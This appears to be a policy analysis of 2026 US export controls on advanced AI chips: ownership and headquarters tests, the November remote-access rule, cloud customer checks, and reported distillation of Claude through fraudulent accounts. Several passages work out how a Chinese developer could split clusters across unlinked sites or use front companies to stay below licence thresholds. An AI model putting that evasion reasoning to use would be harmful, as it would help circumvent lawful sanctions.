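Gibson Dunn objects to the rule mainly because of the burden on exporters. The firm expects it to bring thousands, potentially tens of thousands, of additional companies under a licence requirement. Small exporters that relied on the government's free screening list would have to buy ownership data or search company registers themselves. The registers sometimes won't help, because Russia has let certain companies withhold information about their affiliates since 2022 and China restricts access to some corporate data. The rule moves most of the work of finding hidden owners from BIS, which can draw on classified intelligence and embassy reports, to companies that have neither.

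In reply, BIS points out that the Treasury has long applied a 50% ownership test to its own sanctions list. Exporters already screen for that threshold, so adopting it costs them less than a lower one would. Gibson Dunn accepts that large exporters have the procedures but expects the number and difficulty of cases to rise sharply.

BIS's reply is more convincing for AI chips than for exports in general. Few companies sell advanced chips in bulk, and checking a buyer's owners costs little compared with orders that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. These sellers must already identify a foreign buyer's ultimate parent under the headquarters test. Most of the extra cost would fall on sellers of ordinary goods, because many Entity List entries cover everything under US export jurisdiction. Limiting the rule to advanced chips and servers would probably keep most of its value for compute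 governance and spare sellers of ordinary goods that cost.

Listing by ownership would also harm affiliates that pose no risk. They can ask BIS to amend their owner's entry to exclude them, but Gibson Dunn warns that banks, freight forwarders and exporters may stop dealing with them anyway.

### The headquarters test

A headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, whether or not BIS has listed either of them. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance restating the November 2023 licence requirement, which already applied to Apex because of its parent, Alibaba. The test covers headquarters in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the Megaspeed listing, gives the example of a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Tencent, whose supplier would need a licence.

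The problem seems to have been weak enforcement of existing controls, although Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) treats the guidance as a new restriction. McGuire said BIS had to issue the statement because it had not been enforcing some of its controls. Some Chinese AI companies had apparently concluded that their foreign subsidiaries could buy freely, a confusion Tom's Hardware links to Commerce's decision not to enforce the Biden-era AI diffusion rule on worldwide chip exports. One unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the companies had probably acquired hundreds of thousands of chips this way, though no published shipping data support the figure. McGuire also worried that such subsidiaries could order chips of their own design from TSMC, since the guidance left unclear whether BIS was enforcing the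 extra checks required of the foundry.

Nvidia's accounts give a firmer idea of how much the choice between location and headquarters matters. In November 2025 the company began to classify customers by headquarters, which showed that Chinese-headquartered firms accounted for a further $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings, according to the CBS findings in Ekonomist's *Nvidia’nın en gelişmiş yapay zeka çipleri Çinli şirketlere gidiyor*. These sales may have been lawful, because Nvidia can sell gaming cards and weaker server chips to Chinese firms without a special licence.

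Under the ownership test, an affiliate takes on its listed owner's restrictions, which may cover all American goods, while the headquarters test applies only to advanced computing items. The two tests would treat typical buyers of those items as follows.

| Buyer of advanced chips | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Covered | Covered |
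| Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | Not covered | Covered |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Singapore company | Covered | Not covered |
| Beijing company with an unlisted owner, such as Microblox | Not covered | Covered |
| California subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, buying within the United States | Not covered | Not covered |
| Independent reseller in Singapore | Not covered | Not covered |

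A company cannot escape the headquarters test by founding a subsidiary, because the parent stays where it was. Evaders have to move the headquarters or sell the company, and a real sale means giving up the profits and trusting the buyer. Megaspeed's Chinese parent had sold it before the test took effect. On paper, the group's top company is now Swiftdata of Singapore, but C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that the ultimate owners may have ties to China. Officials or suppliers would have to prove who stands behind the registered owner before either the ownership test or the headquarters test could apply to such a group.

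Chinese-owned companies in California escape both tests for a different reason. A sale within the United States is not an export, so Nvidia can supply them without applying either test. Once they ship the chips abroad, they are the exporters, and both tests apply to the buyer, so their own ownership does not affect whether the shipment needs a licence. Aivres sent at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-east Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Is Nvidia selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in California?*. About $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went to Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani.

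RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, has a parent headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud became one of Nvidia's "preferred partners" within about ten weeks of being incorporated. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 Nvidia servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwan-based company that had until recently mainly imported whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing. To cover companies like these, BIS would need a rule about sellers' owners or domestic sales, and it has neither.

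### Listed universities and their resellers

Both tests are meant for buyers who hide behind another company's name, but several listed Chinese universities bought restricted chips under their own names and published the purchases, as Chinese procurement law requires. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a CNN report of November 19, 2026, that at least six of these universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the previous few months.

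CNN examined nearly 300 procurement records from 90 buyers, most of them universities, and the Taiwanese site UDN summarises the findings in *CNN：至少6所遭美列黑名單中國大學採購輝達晶片*. Harbin Institute of Technology announced in September 2026 that it had bought one A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about $7,000. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military aircraft and missile research, reported buying four of the newer H200s in September and October for about $240,000. BIS has listed that university since 2001 and usually refuses licences to supply it.

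The university bought two of those H200s from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a company for which Reuters could find no contact details. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes the same pattern at other institutions. An earlier Reuters review of tenders, *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, published in January 2024, found that Harbin had bought six A100s in May 2023. None of the suppliers that Reuters identified was Nvidia or a retailer it had approved.

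American law already required a licence for such sales, and the buyer's name was correct on both the list and the invoice. The list failed because a small Chinese reseller with no American business has little to fear from US penalties, and selling the chips is legal in China. The Affiliates Rule would not have helped, because nothing suggests that the universities own these suppliers. BIS could list each reseller by name, but it would have to find them first, and the universities could turn to others.

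Some of the trade may also pass through better-known companies. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with procurement records and found that partners had won contracts from listed and military-linked bodies. The contracts were worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000) on average. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips, but the records don't show that every contract included them.

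Little is known about how the universities' chips reached China. The A100 was on general sale there before the 2022 controls, and Kate Koren, a former export-control official now at CSIS, told CNN that some of the chips could come from old stock. Old stock can't explain the H200s, which Nvidia released after the controls began. Since January 2026 the United States has approved some H200 sales to China case by case, though not to listed buyers, and Reuters has reported small quantities arriving by indirect routes.

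Approved buyers could be another source. The Trump administration cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. One of them, New Matrix, has owners with ties to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, according to New York Times reporting cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*. "Ties" could mean a stake of any size or none, so it is unclear from the report whether the 50% test would cover New Matrix.

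The known purchases are small. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. If all of them were H100s, they would total 887,040 TPP, about 7% of the November rule's threshold for a single data centre. The true total is almost certainly higher, because many institutions post notices only locally or soon remove them. However, CNN could not confirm that suppliers had delivered the chips in every case. The records are better evidence that resellers can get around a listing than that they can equip a large AI developer.

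Counting only outright purchases also misses much of what the universities obtained. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for access to a server with eight H200s, to fine-tune and train AI models. Together the contracts cost 882,700 yuan for the use of sixteen chips, about as much as the university's management school paid in October to buy two (874,700 yuan). The records give little indication of where the rented servers were.

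## The November 2026 remote-access rule: controlling data centres by who their customers are

For years US export controls did not cover renting computing power. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written interpretation of its own regulations, which concluded that the export rules do not apply to providing computing capacity over a network. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, when a customer in Beijing used a server in Malaysia, the customer received the results of a calculation but the chip stayed in Malaysia.

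The opinion became far more important once BIS began to restrict chip exports to China in 2022, because Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced American AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China.

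The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

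### What triggers the licence requirement

The new control, in section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre is giving, or is about to give, certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of the chips in question. These are customers that are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent there. The licence requirement also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia and Iran, but the rule is mainly about China.

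The rule can apply to a data centre anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review points out that it does not cover computing power rented from American data centres, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent a large cluster in Texas without triggering section 744.24, but renting the same cluster in Johor would trigger it.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier gains little by not asking questions. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information on the data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce it later. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier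 must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence. An operator that promises its tenants complete confidentiality will therefore find it hard to buy chips.

The customer checks are wider than the test that triggers the licence. In BIS's wording, the trigger is where the tenant or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and ownership and control appear in the note on customer checks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarises the trigger as including any tenant that Chinese persons own or control. The difference matters for a Singapore company owned personally by a Chinese citizen, because it has no parent company in China. Holland & Knight think the note extends "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. BIS's stated aim was to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring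 or spinning off a subsidiary. A cautious supplier that found that a Chinese citizen owned the customer would probably apply for a licence or refuse the order.

The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a data centre rents chips to a Singapore company with no Chinese owners, and that company uses them to train an AI model for a client in Shanghai. BIS treats this as computing power provided "for" the Shanghai client. It takes the same view if the Singapore company participates in the training or supplies the client with models. Read literally, the part about supplying models could include a European developer that trains a model for general sale and has one Chinese customer. The passage that Holland & Knight quote from the rule's preamble sets no minimum for how much of the developer's work must be for that customer.

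BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial to direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS could therefore allow a Chinese company to rent chips that it would not allow it to buy.

### Chips and services already in place

A data centre can lawfully import chips for local customers and start serving a Chinese customer a year later. BIS treats this change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator of the chips needs a licence for it, even if it had no part in the original import. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) traces this duty to section 744.24(e).

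Companies also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. US rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies cannot rely on this exemption if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

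If an operator was already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The deadline is February 17, 2027, counting from November 19. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume" here, though 12,000,000 TPP is the natural reading. BIS says an operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a growing company that needs new chips every year, but weaker for one that has all the hardware it needs and plans to run it until it wears out.

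The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts according to a user's past behaviour. The data centre must provide the computing power only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and its own checks to BIS. The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Compliance will be difficult to verify, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the supplier knows only what the operator and tenant tell it. Katten found a contradiction in the rule. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble suggests that operators already serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before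 relying on it.

### The threshold in chips

BIS did not translate 12,000,000 TPP into hardware. National Law Review made the following estimates, using manufacturers' performance figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
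| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The H100 figure is slightly lower than the 15,840 TPP calculated from the chip's rounded speed, but both give 758 chips. As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to reach the threshold unless BIS raises it.

The threshold is low for a commercial data centre. It is equivalent to 758 H100s, which need about 1.1 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 18 megawatts that Speedmatrix leased from DayOne could power enough H100s to reach about 17 times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. This is more than twice the new threshold, although it applied to shipments to a customer rather than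 rentals to Chinese companies.

The rule does not cover small rentals. Northwestern Polytechnical's two contracts for sixteen H200s come to about 250,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold, so they would probably not have triggered section 744.24 on their own even if the servers had been abroad.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not on how long it uses them. As the rule is worded, a Chinese tenant could rent 750 H100s for a year and stay under the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week. The limit mainly hinders developers that need a large model quickly, because a developer that can wait can do more total computing with the smaller cluster.

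The rule is less clear about how to count several tenants. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each has 7,920,000 TPP, below the threshold, but together they have 15,840,000. WilmerHale count the access that covered companies receive, which suggests adding the two together. Katten count the access of a single company and advise operators to track each customer group separately. The rule's summary refers to "companies" and its preamble to "an entity". An operator that relied on the single-company reading could fill a large data centre with unrelated Chinese tenants, each below the threshold, without applying for a licence.

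### One tenant with 2,000 H100s

A developer headquartered in China might want to rent 2,000 H100s in a country outside the United States. These have 2,000 × 15,840 = 31,680,000 TPP in total, more than two and a half times the threshold. The developer could stay below the threshold at each site by splitting the chips across three sites, with 667, 667 and 666 chips. Two sites would not be enough, because 1,000 H100s already exceed the threshold.

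| Arrangement | Most TPP at any site | TPP that BIS would count | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 31,680,000 | 31,680,000 | Yes |
| Three linked sites | 10,565,280 | 31,680,000 | Yes |
| Three unlinked sites | 10,565,280 | 10,565,280 at most, each site separately | No |

Sites are "linked" if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The link can be digital, so the buildings do not need a dedicated cable between them.

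The unlinked arrangement may still need a licence under the 2023 headquarters test, which applies to advanced chips supplied "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says that this includes chips in a data centre of any size where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of the total computing power. If the three sites contained only the developer's 2,000 chips, it would be the sole user of each, and BIS would expect a licence. To avoid both rules, the developer would have to rent space in three shared data centres where other customers use at least as much computing power as it does. A site with 667 H100s for the developer would need at least 1,334 in total.

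How much the developer loses by splitting its chips depends on how it uses them. Training one model on 667 chips takes about three times as long as on 2,000 if both clusters work equally efficiently, so a two-month job would take about six months. The developer loses little if it is running finished models for users or many separate experiments, because each site can do its own share of the work.

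The developer could also use its own software to coordinate training across the three sites. Sharing one job might make the sites "linked", although the definition fits sites that an operator has pooled better than sites that a tenant connects. If three unrelated companies ran the sites, each would see one medium-sized customer exchanging data over the internet. The companies and their suppliers might not know about the other sites, and the licence requirement depends on what they know.

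Splitting also has lawful uses. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. A company that follows this advice may end up with much the same arrangement as one trying to evade the rule.

### Who has to identify the tenants

In section 744.24, BIS defines a class of tenants by where they are headquartered and how much computing power they use, rather than naming companies. It leaves suppliers and operators to work out who belongs to the class. This avoids the delay of finding and listing each new company, because a Chinese company's new subsidiary is in the class from its first day. If Speedmatrix ran chips in Johor for Alibaba, as The New York Times reported, it would need a licence to continue above the threshold, whether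 or not BIS had listed either company.

The duty to identify customers passes down a chain of companies. A server maker in Taiwan that sells to an operator in Malaysia has to ask the operator how it checks its customers. The operator has to ask its tenants who owns them and what they use the chips for. A tenant that resells computing power or trains models for others must find out about its own clients. The server maker has no contract with most of these companies, so it relies on what the operator passes on. WilmerHale notes that liability extends to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and that data centres run abroad by American companies are not exempt.

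Katten advise operators to write the checks into their contracts. Tenants would have to declare how they use the chips and promise not to resell them to covered companies, and the operator could audit a tenant or cut it off. Katten also suggest that banks check a data centre's customers before lending and make a breach of the rule a possible ground for default, which would let a lender enforce the rule against an operator that BIS has never contacted.

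This system deals better with missing information than with false information. A supplier that receives no answer must assume the worst, but one that receives a plausible false answer may have no "knowledge" and so need no licence. A front company could provide a Singapore registration and the name of a local director. Operators can test such claims only as far as their identity checks on customer accounts allow. The strict liability of the suspended Affiliates Rule would give suppliers a stronger reason to investigate, but it would also punish suppliers that a tenant had deceived.

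BIS kept the power to inform a company, by letter or by amending the regulations, that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain recipients or destinations. BIS could therefore warn suppliers about one data centre without adding its operator to the Entity List. But a private letter binds only the companies that receive it, so other suppliers could still ship.

### The licence requirement for five countries

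The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. This requirement applies whatever the chips are for. According to National Law Review, BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and whether its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials.

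In these five countries, BIS depends less on what a supplier knows. Officials see each application before the chips leave and can ask about tenants, so a front company would have to deceive BIS as well as the supplier. Elsewhere, the supplier may be the only one checking. Evaders therefore have a reason to move their data centres to countries not on the list. BIS has warned that Commerce may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips.

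Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report that identifies the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, along with the products, quantities and TPP. These companies are still subject to section 744.24. An American cloud company could import 2,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence if it planned to serve local customers, but would need one before renting them to the Chinese developer in the example above.

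Read literally, the exemption can cover American companies with Chinese owners, because it requires only the company or its ultimate parent to be based in the United States. RiCloud AI of San Jose, which has a parent in Shenzhen, would qualify if it opened a data centre in Malaysia. Its supplier would still need a licence under the 2023 headquarters test because of the Chinese parent.

### Whether BIS has the authority

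The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the movement and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to go further and regulate a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already own. The firm doubts that BIS has legal authority for the whole rule.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments, because the chips cross a border and export rules have long made licences depend on how the buyer will use an item. Its case is weaker for chips that are already installed. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, which supports BIS's view that a new Chinese tenant can amount to a transfer. An operator could reply that the end user and end use are the same, because it still has the chips and still uses them to run a data centre.

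The rule is hardest to defend for existing services. If a Chinese tenant was using the chips before November 19 and continues to do so, there is no new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break after the 90 days. That may be why BIS threatened future restrictions rather than a penalty for the service itself.

BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, may also count against it. WilmerHale infer from this support that the agency thought it needed a new law. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

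### Whether the services were already barred

BIS also claims that some of these rentals have required a licence since 2023. In the preamble, it says the older control on chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that such a company receives or uses directly. On this reading, the control always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its computing power. BIS advises anyone who has broken the rule to report themselves.

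Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) claims about past data-centre arrangements contestable, and Wiley's account contradicts them. Wiley says that, before the new rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries. The example in the 2023 control also weighs against BIS's reading. BIS illustrated the phrase "for an entity" with a cloud provider headquartered in China but located abroad, which would itself receive the chips. A foreign operator with a Chinese tenant is a different case, though the example does not limit the rule to the situation it describes.

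BIS can partly reconcile its position with the 2009 opinion, which addressed whether a company exports something when it rents out computing power. The 2023 control covers the earlier shipment of the chip, and a supplier could have sent a chip to Malaysia "for" a Chinese company even if the later rental was not an export. This argument is strongest when a Chinese company arranged the purchase or reserved the whole data centre in advance. It is weaker when the operator bought the chips for general use and a Chinese tenant later rented 51% of them.

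BIS's more recent guidance did not clearly warn operators. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that its guidance on the headquarters test did not require them to stop using advanced chips they already had. This assurance covered only operators who otherwise complied with the export rules, so it did not approve rentals to Chinese companies. But an operator who read it alongside the 2009 opinion could reasonably have concluded that such rentals were allowed. A court might accept BIS's reading for future shipments and still hesitate to punish companies for past ones.

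### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could end much of the dispute over authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). BIS could then regulate the rental itself without having to treat a new tenant as a transfer of the chip. The bill might not settle whether rentals between 2023 and 2026 were legal.

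The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. The annual defence bill offered one way to enact it. In early December 2026, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. These deal with chip sales to China, chipmaking equipment and the tracking of exported chips. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, and Congress had not yet released the final text. If the act does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

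## Cloud accounts: identity checks, bans and replacement accounts

The November 2026 remote-access rule, section 744.24, depends on operators knowing where their tenants are headquartered. An operator usually has to start from what the tenant supplied when signing up for an account. American cloud companies don't all ask new customers for the same data, but they normally require an email address and a payment method, according to industry comments that BIS summarised in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The provider can also record the network address from which a customer connects, and a business customer may declare a company name.

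The details attached to a cloud account are poor evidence of who is behind it. An email address takes minutes to create. The name on a bank card may belong to an employee or a reseller, and a network address identifies a connection, which may run through another country. A company name is unverified until the provider checks it against a register, and even a registered company may be a front. If a government listed the account itself, the listing would block the holder only until they opened another. American proposals have therefore tried to link each account to a verified customer whom the government can bar.

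### Verifying the customer

Banks have long had to identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers do the same for anyone who rents very large amounts of computing power. At the time, American providers had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced chips.

BIS published a broader plan on January 29, 2024, covering "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computers on which customers run their own software. The plan's main purpose was to help investigators trace foreign hackers, who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones.

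| | Egan and Heim's scheme | BIS's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | Those near or above a limit on total computation | All customers supply data; the provider verifies foreign ones |
| Data on the customer | Proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, tax number | Name, address, email, telephone, payment details, network addresses |
| Data on owners | Name, birth date, nationality, home address, government identity number | The same data as for the customer |
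| Which owners | Anyone with substantial control or at least 25% | Anyone with substantial control or at least 25% |

The 25% threshold is half that of the suspended Affiliates Rule, so a provider would have learned of minority owners whom that rule does not cover. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them was unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

Under the BIS plan, each provider could design its own checks if they gave it a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. It would have to decide when to refuse, monitor or close an account it couldn't verify, and offer a remedy to honest customers who failed the check or whose stolen details someone else had used. The provider would keep its evidence for two years after the account's last use or closure. But it would have to sort foreign customers from American ones before it had verified anybody, and BIS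 asked the public whether the proposed data were good enough for that.

Egan and Heim would have exempted nearly all customers from identity checks. They suggested starting the checks at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers could measure a customer's computation without reading the customer's data, because they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations.

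A limit on total computation also deals with a weakness of the November 2026 rule, whose threshold allows a tenant to rent 750 H100s for a year but not 800 for a week. The year-long rental provides 6,570,000 chip-hours, about 49 times the 134,400 of the week-long one. A limit on total computation could catch the year-long rental unless the tenant divided it among several accounts. Egan and Heim took this problem seriously because some customers of American banks had split their payments into smaller ones when banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

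The 2024 proposal would separately require a provider to tell BIS whenever a foreign customer used its service to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. BIS planned to define such models later by technical conditions, possibly including the amount of computation. The report would identify the customer but would not in itself stop the training.

### Resellers and the power to bar a customer

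Resellers would have had to run identity checks too. BIS proposed to treat American resellers as providers with their own duties. A provider could work with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent programme, and the provider would have to give BIS a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not carrying out its checks, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would give foreign resellers a commercial reason to identify their customers even if US officials could not easily penalise them.

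The duties applied only to American providers, and BIS excluded their foreign subsidiaries. The proposal would therefore have covered a cluster that a Chinese developer rented from an American company in Texas, but not one that Speedmatrix ran in Johor. Section 744.24 does not cover the Texas cluster.

BIS also proposed letting the Commerce Secretary, after an investigation, forbid American providers to open or maintain accounts for a particular foreign person, or allow the accounts only on certain conditions. The person would need to have a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others used for it. The Secretary could take similar action against customers in a whole country if a significant number of people there did either.

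The listing would thus have named a customer or a country. Because the ban covered accounts opened "on behalf of" a barred person, using a new login or a purchasing agent would not have made access legal, but the provider would still have had to recognise the customer. A Chinese developer would not have met the test of malicious cyber activity merely by renting chips to train an ordinary chatbot.

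A ban would have taken effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. The notice would have explained the grounds and given other businesses time to adjust, but the barred customer could have used that month to copy its data and leave. The Secretary would also have had to consult other agencies and consider the effect on legitimate business, so a hacker who changes servers within days would often have left before the ban applied.

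Some commenters had warned BIS in 2021 that such actors were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal but argued that flaws in the plan would make it ineffective. Cost was another concern. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, noted that most of the group's members, which include web hosts and data centres, are small or medium-sized businesses. BIS estimated that the rule could affect from 25 to 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also resold cloud services.

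Comments were due by April 29, 2024, according to BIS. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, although its summary relies on a copy from March 2025. The plan lost part of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training.

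### Naming remote users in a licence application

BIS has since obtained some of the same information through chip licences. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, relaxed the policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China and Macau. BIS now reviews licence applications for these exports case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial, but only if the exporter supplies certifications, several of which concern people who will use the chips over a network.

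An American exporter that wants to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company must give BIS a list of the customers who are expected to rent the chips and are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The list must also include customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The exporter has to get the names from the cloud company or another party that knows them.

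The exporter must also confirm that no one on the Entity List and no military or military-intelligence user will have remote access to the chips. It must obtain a description of the cloud company's customer checks and pass it to BIS. A cloud company that received H200s on these terms could not rent them to a listed university such as Northwestern Polytechnical.

These conditions give the Entity List an effect on services that it does not have by itself. They also let officials see tenants' names before the chips leave the United States, while they can still block the supply by refusing a licence. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each list of users.

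The information is weaker once the chips are in China. The rule requires information about "intended" users and does not specify how the exporter should report tenants who sign up later, though BIS could add such a duty to an individual licence. BIS says it will routinely confirm that the certifications are accurate, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. In practice, the exporter will often depend on the cloud company's word about its customers, and so will BIS unless it can inspect the records or has its own intelligence.

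Some conditions also cover the models that tenants train on the chips. Without BIS authorisation, the cloud company may not transfer a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) to a user not disclosed in the application. It also may not give a barred party remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, this would prohibit a researcher at a listed university from using a public chatbot trained on licensed H200s. A chatbot company that knows its users mainly by their logins would find that condition hard to meet.

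### Evidence from banned AI accounts

The best public evidence on account bans comes from companies that sell access to AI models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers can train their own models on such answers, a method called distillation. According to Anthropic, the three companies gained access through commercial proxy services that spread requests across many accounts.

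Anthropic later made larger accusations. In June it told two US senators that Alibaba's AI team had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a September report that focused on Moonshot. The last column below shows the number of exchanges per account, where an exchange is a prompt and its answer.

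| Developer accused | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before February 23, 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
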